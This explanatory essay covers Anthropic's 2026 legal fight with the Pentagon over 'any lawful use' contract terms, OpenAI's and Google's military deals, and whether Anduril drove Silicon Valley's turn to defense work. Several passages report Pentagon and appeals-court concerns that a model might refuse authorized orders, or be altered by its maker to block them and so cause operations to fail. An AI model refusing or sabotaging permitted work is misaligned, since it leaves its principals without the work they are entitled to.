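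In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Under such terms, the government may use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier cannot add further limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to recount what happened next. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on February 26.

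Amodei did not object to military work in general. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He objected to surveillance because of a gap in the law. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this kind of surveillance.

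The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic feared, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. But it objected to a supplier setting the limits. Officials did not want to ask permission in the middle of an operation, or to discover that a model would refuse an order its makers disliked. This concern is serious because an AI company trains the model's behavior and keeps issuing new versions, whereas a missile maker has no say over the target once it has delivered the missile. Government lawyers later argued that a model is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check it the way it would check hardware.

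On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, an order that, as worded, covered Anduril. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

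Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had relied on two different laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's supporters included former heads of the armed services, retired senior officers, technology trade associations, 149 former judges, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

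The two courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, calling the government's evidence "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes her as writing that the government acted to punish Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government, and had no clear reason to believe the company would sabotage its model. Lin struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one designation, but did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The government can reject a supplier's terms as any customer can, but it may not use its other powers to punish the supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

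On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation, so the courts differed over the government's motive as well as the two statutes.

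The Pentagon's conduct gives some support to each view. It wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is odd if it suspected the company might commit sabotage, though replacing software that people rely on does take time. The Pentagon could have dealt with the risk of a model refusing instructions by not renewing the contract. Its order to contractors also covered business unrelated to the military, which is hard to explain as a precaution.

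On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

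### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had accepted similar principles, with no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI would also run the models on its own cloud systems, keep control of their safety features and involve employees with security clearances. But the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, and its limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had refused this arrangement.

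Many users deleted ChatGPT in protest, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Altman conceded that the deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, public pressure led OpenAI to add an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans to the deal it had already signed. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

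Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work and had earlier developed augmented reality glasses at Meta, resigned on March 7. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

Google followed in late April, when it agreed to the classified use of Gemini. According to press accounts of the contract, both sides stated that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract also gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and required it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which left the company little power to enforce that stated intention.

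Google signed the agreement even though employees had written to Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. Counts of the signatures range from about 600 to 1,000, compared with more than 4,000 on the Maven letter, when the company was much smaller. The employees argued that Google couldn't see what the military did with its models on a classified network, so it couldn't know whether anyone was respecting its limits.

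### Whether to work with the military, and on what terms

Anduril took no part in these negotiations, but its leaders sided with the Pentagon on the principle. Luckey wrote on X that the real issue was democracy: "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even a seemingly innocent term, such as a ban on targeting civilians, would give a company power, because someone must decide who counts as a civilian. Stephens made a related argument in his 2026 essay on the dispute.

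Luckey's argument is stronger against a supplier that wants to rule on individual operations than against one that states its conditions before signing, because the elected government can reject those conditions and buy from somebody else. Private companies refuse business every day without threatening democracy. His concern is more serious if only one or two companies can supply what the military needs, but the Pentagon found several willing replacements for Anthropic within weeks.

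By then, people were confusing the question of whether a technology company should work with the military at all with the question of who sets the limits once it has agreed. The Maven signers said that Google should not do military work, while Anduril, and eventually Anthropic too, said that such work was right. Anthropic and Anduril disagreed about who should set the limits, and Kalinowski, who accepted military work, was closer to Anthropic. Anthropic's models had been on classified systems well before OpenAI or Google signed agreements to put theirs there, so treating the 2026 dispute as a repeat of 2018 wrongly counts Anthropic among the companies that refused to help the military.

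## Whether Anduril caused the change or benefited from it

By 2026 most of the leading AI companies were doing defense work, as Anduril had urged Silicon Valley to do in 2018. People have attributed this change to Anduril, the older, related company Palantir, foreign wars and politics, easier Pentagon contracts, or the declining power of tech employees. Several of these causes probably worked together. But they imply different things about which companies should have taken up defense work first, and when, so the dates when companies actually did offer a partial test.

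### The case for Anduril

In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), a research institute at Stanford, Palmer Luckey described a "national divorce" between the technology industry and national security in the years before he founded Anduril. He said he had wanted to move engineers from advertising and entertainment companies into defense work. His aim does not prove that other companies changed because of him. By the time of the interview, Anduril had about 7,000 employees, a tenth as many as Google's parent company had during the Maven protest.

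Journalists have made larger claims for Luckey. Mathews (2024) called him "the face of change in the defense industry". A Financial Times profile, quoted in The Spectator's *Is Anduril Industries building the future of warfare?*, considered him "arguably the most crucial figure" in bringing Silicon Valley to national security. The Spectator's writer was more skeptical and thought that Luckey's showmanship appealed to both reporters and investors. His mullet and Hawaiian shirts make him a good subject for a profile, but his prominence in the press doesn't show that he caused the change.

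Anduril's investors also credit founders. Andreessen Horowitz has argued that "America's most innovative founders" are building the tools soldiers need, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund, where Trae Stephens is a partner, are major investors in Anduril and stand to gain if customers and future shareholders believe this account.

If Anduril led the way by proving defense work profitable and respectable, other companies should have entered the field after its successes. Anduril has proved that a weapons start-up can grow fast and that investors will pay a great deal for one, but it has not clearly shown that one can be profitable. Luckey told the Hoover Institution that Anduril's most mature products earn a margin of about 40%, but that the company spends the money on developing others, and that he was not worried about when it would turn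 a profit overall.

Defense work was also slow to become respectable in Silicon Valley. Billy Thalheimer, who runs a company that builds electric seagliders for military and other uses, attended the start-up program Y Combinator in 2021. He remembered "a real stigma against defense tech" there, at a time when investors already valued Anduril at several billion dollars. He was quoted in Sheera Frenkel's August 2025 report for the New York Times, which San Jose Inside republished as *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*. The Washington Times (2025) wrote in October that many liberal peers in Silicon Valley still saw Luckey as an outlier, although he said that was changing.

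### Palantir's earlier example

Palantir has a similar but older claim to have led the change. It began in 2003 with early money from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that the CIA helped set up, and was working for national security agencies by 2008. In 2016 it sued the Army, successfully arguing that officials had planned to develop their own intelligence software without properly considering commercial products.

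Palantir's suit mattered to later companies because it put pressure on the military to consider products already on sale. Glickman (2025) reports in *The War Over Defense Tech* that Stephens has said this case and a 2014 suit by SpaceX against the Air Force helped Anduril win contracts. Stephens used to work at Palantir, so he may be generous to it, but his account is still significant because he is Anduril's chair and gives other companies some of the credit.

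In a letter to shareholders in May 2025, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote that some in Silicon Valley had "begun following our lead". He has as much reason to say so as Luckey does, and Palantir has more documented ties to the AI companies than Anduril. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reports that Palantir joined Microsoft in August 2024 to offer AI services centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings. Three months later, Palantir also partnered with Anthropic.

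Palantir also had influence through personal contacts. In June 2025 the Army swore in four current and former technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new advisory unit, Detachment 201. One was Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. An Army spokesman told Frenkel that officials had called Sankar and that he recommended the other three: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had recently left OpenAI.

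Palantir's example explains less of the timing. The company had been selling to national security agencies for a decade when Google's employees rebelled over Maven, and its success had evidently not persuaded them. Palantir gave AI companies a practical way into classified work once they wanted it, but something else must have changed for them to want it in 2024.

### Wars, China and politics

Frenkel's report attributes the turn toward defense to a new political climate, competition with China, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where drones and AI-backed weapons became crucial. Engineers and executives told her that, because of these wars, the idea that the military with the best technology would win the next war no longer seemed theoretical. She described Anduril as "one beneficiary of the shift".

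If events drove the change, companies with little connection to one another should have moved toward defense work at about the same time, whether or not they dealt with Anduril. The four main AI companies did, within thirteen months. But Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and OpenAI kept its ban on military use for almost two more years. In May 2023, OpenAI would not answer questions about a military intelligence agency's use of ChatGPT, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). The likeliest reason for the delay is that AI companies had little that an army would have wanted to buy when the war began, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022.

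American politics explains the later steps better than the first ones. OpenAI dropped its ban a year before Donald Trump returned to office, and Meta announced its exception the day before he won the election. Google abandoned its weapons pledge two weeks after his inauguration. Some executives may have been preparing for a Trump victory, but his administration can't have started the process, even if it later demanded much broader terms.

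Companies could turn to defense for the money without anyone changing their views. *Why Silicon Valley is arming up with defense contracts* (Dodds, 2025) describes what the entrepreneur Prescott Watson called the "green to guns pipeline", in which climate start-ups presented themselves as defense companies after the 2024 election. Magrathea Metals, which extracts magnesium from seawater, had advertised its environmental benefits and now warned of a national security emergency. "We actually do the exact same work; nothing changes," said its chief executive, Alex Grant. Grant had long been hawkish on Russia and China and had worked with the Pentagon for two and a half years, so he was not simply pretending, but he chose the pitch most likely to bring in money.

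Investors had financial reasons of their own. In *The Defense Tech Paradox, with Susannah Glickman*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Manes, Glickman and Patja, 2025), Glickman argues that the end of very low interest rates made defense look like a hedge against speculative bets such as the metaverse. Investors who reason this way need to believe only that the Pentagon will keep paying its contractors.

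### An easier customer

The Pentagon also changed how it buys. Its Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit, disappointed at first. Start-ups complained that its paperwork still took too long, and Ashton Carter, the defense secretary who created it, admitted in 2016 that it had not been as agile as the companies it was trying to recruit.

The unit relies heavily on Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of the rules for ordinary Pentagon contracts. Those rules cover matters such as competition, accounting and intellectual property, and a start-up may need specialist lawyers to follow them. Under an Other Transaction agreement, the two sides can negotiate many of these terms. The military typically pays for a prototype. If it works, and the company won the original award in a competition, the military can order production without holding another one.

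The Pentagon made about 1,700 Other Transaction awards in 2019 and about 7,400 in 2024. Adam Bry, the founder of the drone maker Skydio, told Frenkel that his first contract to supply the Army took three years to sign, while a new one in 2025 took less than a month. But one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Other Transaction agreements are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

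AI firms seem to have been interested in Pentagon work before the big AI companies loosened their rules. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of various sizes. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its purchasing process, and preferred flexible agreements that the Pentagon could sign quickly. Bowne finished the work before any of the four big AI companies changed its rules. He is a military lawyer who wanted the Pentagon to use more such agreements, but his findings are consistent with earlier surveys of engineers, which also found plenty of willingness to do defense work.

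However, bad paperwork can't explain why those companies had banned military uses in the first place, since a company that finds a customer too troublesome can choose not to bid. Easier contracts made dropping the bans more worthwhile, but they probably helped drone start-ups more, which had no bans to drop and could run out of money while they waited.

Glickman, a historian at Stony Brook University, sees these purchasing changes as part of a longer government effort to build a market for defense start-ups. The CIA helped create In-Q-Tel in 1998. The Obama administration added the Defense Innovation Unit, and between 2017 and 2019 the Army, Navy and Air Force each set up an office to find contracts for start-ups. She argues that venture capitalists then saw a chance to make nearly guaranteed profits from companies the government was already supporting.

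According to her history, when Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, visited the Defense Innovation Unit in 2017, its leaders arranged a dinner for him with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator. Mattis heard that Silicon Valley was interested in defense. Luckey and his partners founded Anduril that same year, and it had hardly anything to show at the time. Andreessen's firm later became one of Anduril's main investors, and Altman was leading OpenAI when it dropped its ban on military use.

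Glickman overstates In-Q-Tel's role when she writes that it "assured the success" of Anduril, which also had Luckey's fortune and Peter Thiel's connections. She also cites two former heads of the Defense Innovation Unit who complained that most Pentagon contracts still went to the prime contractors in 2023, so if the government was building a market for newcomers, it was doing so slowly.

Nick Srnicek, who writes about the economics of digital platforms, focuses more on the largest technology companies. In an extract from his book *Silicon Empires*, quoted in Briefly's *How AI Companies Got Caught Up in US Military Efforts*, he treats the four AI companies' reversals as a single shift. Public Seminar (2026) places the book's argument within a wider break with the free-market ideals that once dominated Silicon Valley, as big technology companies and the state grow together. On this view, the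 AI companies would have moved toward the military with or without Anduril.

Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), a review of Srnicek's book, says that the prospect of lavish Pentagon funding was too tempting to refuse. This is more plausible for a start-up than for Google, for which a contract worth up to $200 million is tiny. The explanation is more plausible if the companies also expected much larger contracts later, or wanted the goodwill of a government that could regulate them.

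### Employees with less power

Google's management gave in to its staff in 2018 but not in 2026. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, blames workers' loss of leverage. She told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had made it harder for tech workers to organize, and that companies hoped AI might even replace engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists. A pseudonymous Google employee similarly told Dodds that the mass layoffs had emboldened management to suppress its critics and pursue military contracts.

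Both were critics of Google's military work, but the tactics they describe would have made a difference. The Maven letter spread inside the company, where thousands of people could see that their colleagues had signed. According to a Google DeepMind researcher, some employees in 2026 did not know there was a letter, because management had never clearly told them about the contract.

A loss of employee leverage doesn't explain OpenAI's change, though. In November 2023 nearly all of its staff threatened to quit unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired, and the board gave way. Employees rarely have more leverage than that. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use less than two months later, and the staff did not use that leverage to get it restored. In any case, a loss of leverage explains why managers could ignore objections to military contracts, but not why they wanted the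 contracts.

### What the dates rule out

If Anduril's partnerships had opened the AI companies to military work, they should have come before the companies loosened their rules.

| Company | First loosened its rules | Announced a partnership with Anduril |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | December 2024 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | None known |
| Meta | November 2024 | May 2025 |
| Google | February 2025 | None known |

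OpenAI dropped its ban eleven months before its deal with Anduril, and Meta changed its policy six months before its own deal. Judging by the public record, the partnerships were therefore a result of the companies' new openness to defense work.

Private talks could have begun earlier, since companies negotiate deals before announcing them. This is a real possibility for Meta, which on the day it announced its exception named Anduril among the contractors that would use Llama. Anduril may have asked for the change, but so may any of the other contractors on the list, several of which are far larger.

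Microsoft is a more likely cause of OpenAI's turn toward defense work than Anduril. The Intercept (2024), which first reported that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use, quoted two experts who pointed to the company's close partnership with Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. WIRED later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft as far back as 2023, while the ban still stood. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* called this an apparent workaround.

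### Influence that contracts would not show

Anduril's defenders can reply that this test measures the wrong kind of influence, because Anduril could have changed people's minds in ways that wouldn't appear in a contract or a usage policy. By January 2024, investors had valued Anduril at $8.5 billion, and it had spent more than six years hiring engineers for work that Google's staff had rejected. An executive who feared that a military contract would drive away talent might have worried less after seeing Anduril do this. Investors such as Thrive Capital, which has led funding rounds for both OpenAI and Anduril, could pass the same lesson from one company to another. An engineer who joined Anduril and enjoyed the work might persuade former colleagues that it was respectable.

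This is the best argument that Anduril caused the change, and some of it is probably true, since a company so successful and widely discussed is likely to have affected other companies nearby. But the same argument applies to Palantir, which had been setting its example for longer. The argument also makes Anduril's influence very hard to measure. Internal messages from 2023, or a frank account by someone who helped rewrite OpenAI's policy, might show whether executives had Anduril in mind. In public they cited cybersecurity, democracy and foreign competition, but executives rarely credit another company for their decisions.

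Anduril's influence in Washington is easier to see. JD Vance invested in the company before he became vice president, and Michael Obadal, one of its former senior directors, is now under secretary of the Army. But both took office in 2025, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had turned toward defense work.

### What students think

If Anduril had made weapons work more respectable, repeated surveys of young engineers might show it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Its main results come from the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 61 in Canada and 29 in the United States.

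In this group, 48% had no concern about their labor being used for military purposes, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Among men, 58% had no concern, compared with 30% of other respondents. Many of the worried students said their decision would depend on the job. One would still apply to a company that sold cloud services to the military, but would consider those sales before accepting an offer. Pay ranked first among the six listed considerations in choosing a job, and ethics ranked last.

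The students also guessed that only 17% of people in their field shared the concern about military work, when 30% of the respondents did. This underestimate may help explain why protests have become harder to organize, since people are less likely to speak up if they think few others agree.

The study can't show whether attitudes have changed, because the researchers asked their questions only once and nobody asked similar students the same questions in 2018. CSET and RAND asked different questions of different people, most of them already working, so comparing their percentages with these wouldn't reliably show a trend. The sample is also small, mostly Canadian and made up of volunteers. Many respondents were anxious about a bad job market, which could make them less choosy about jobs regardless of their views on weapons. Abdalla and colleagues describe their work as a pilot and call for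 a larger survey that would follow students' views over time.
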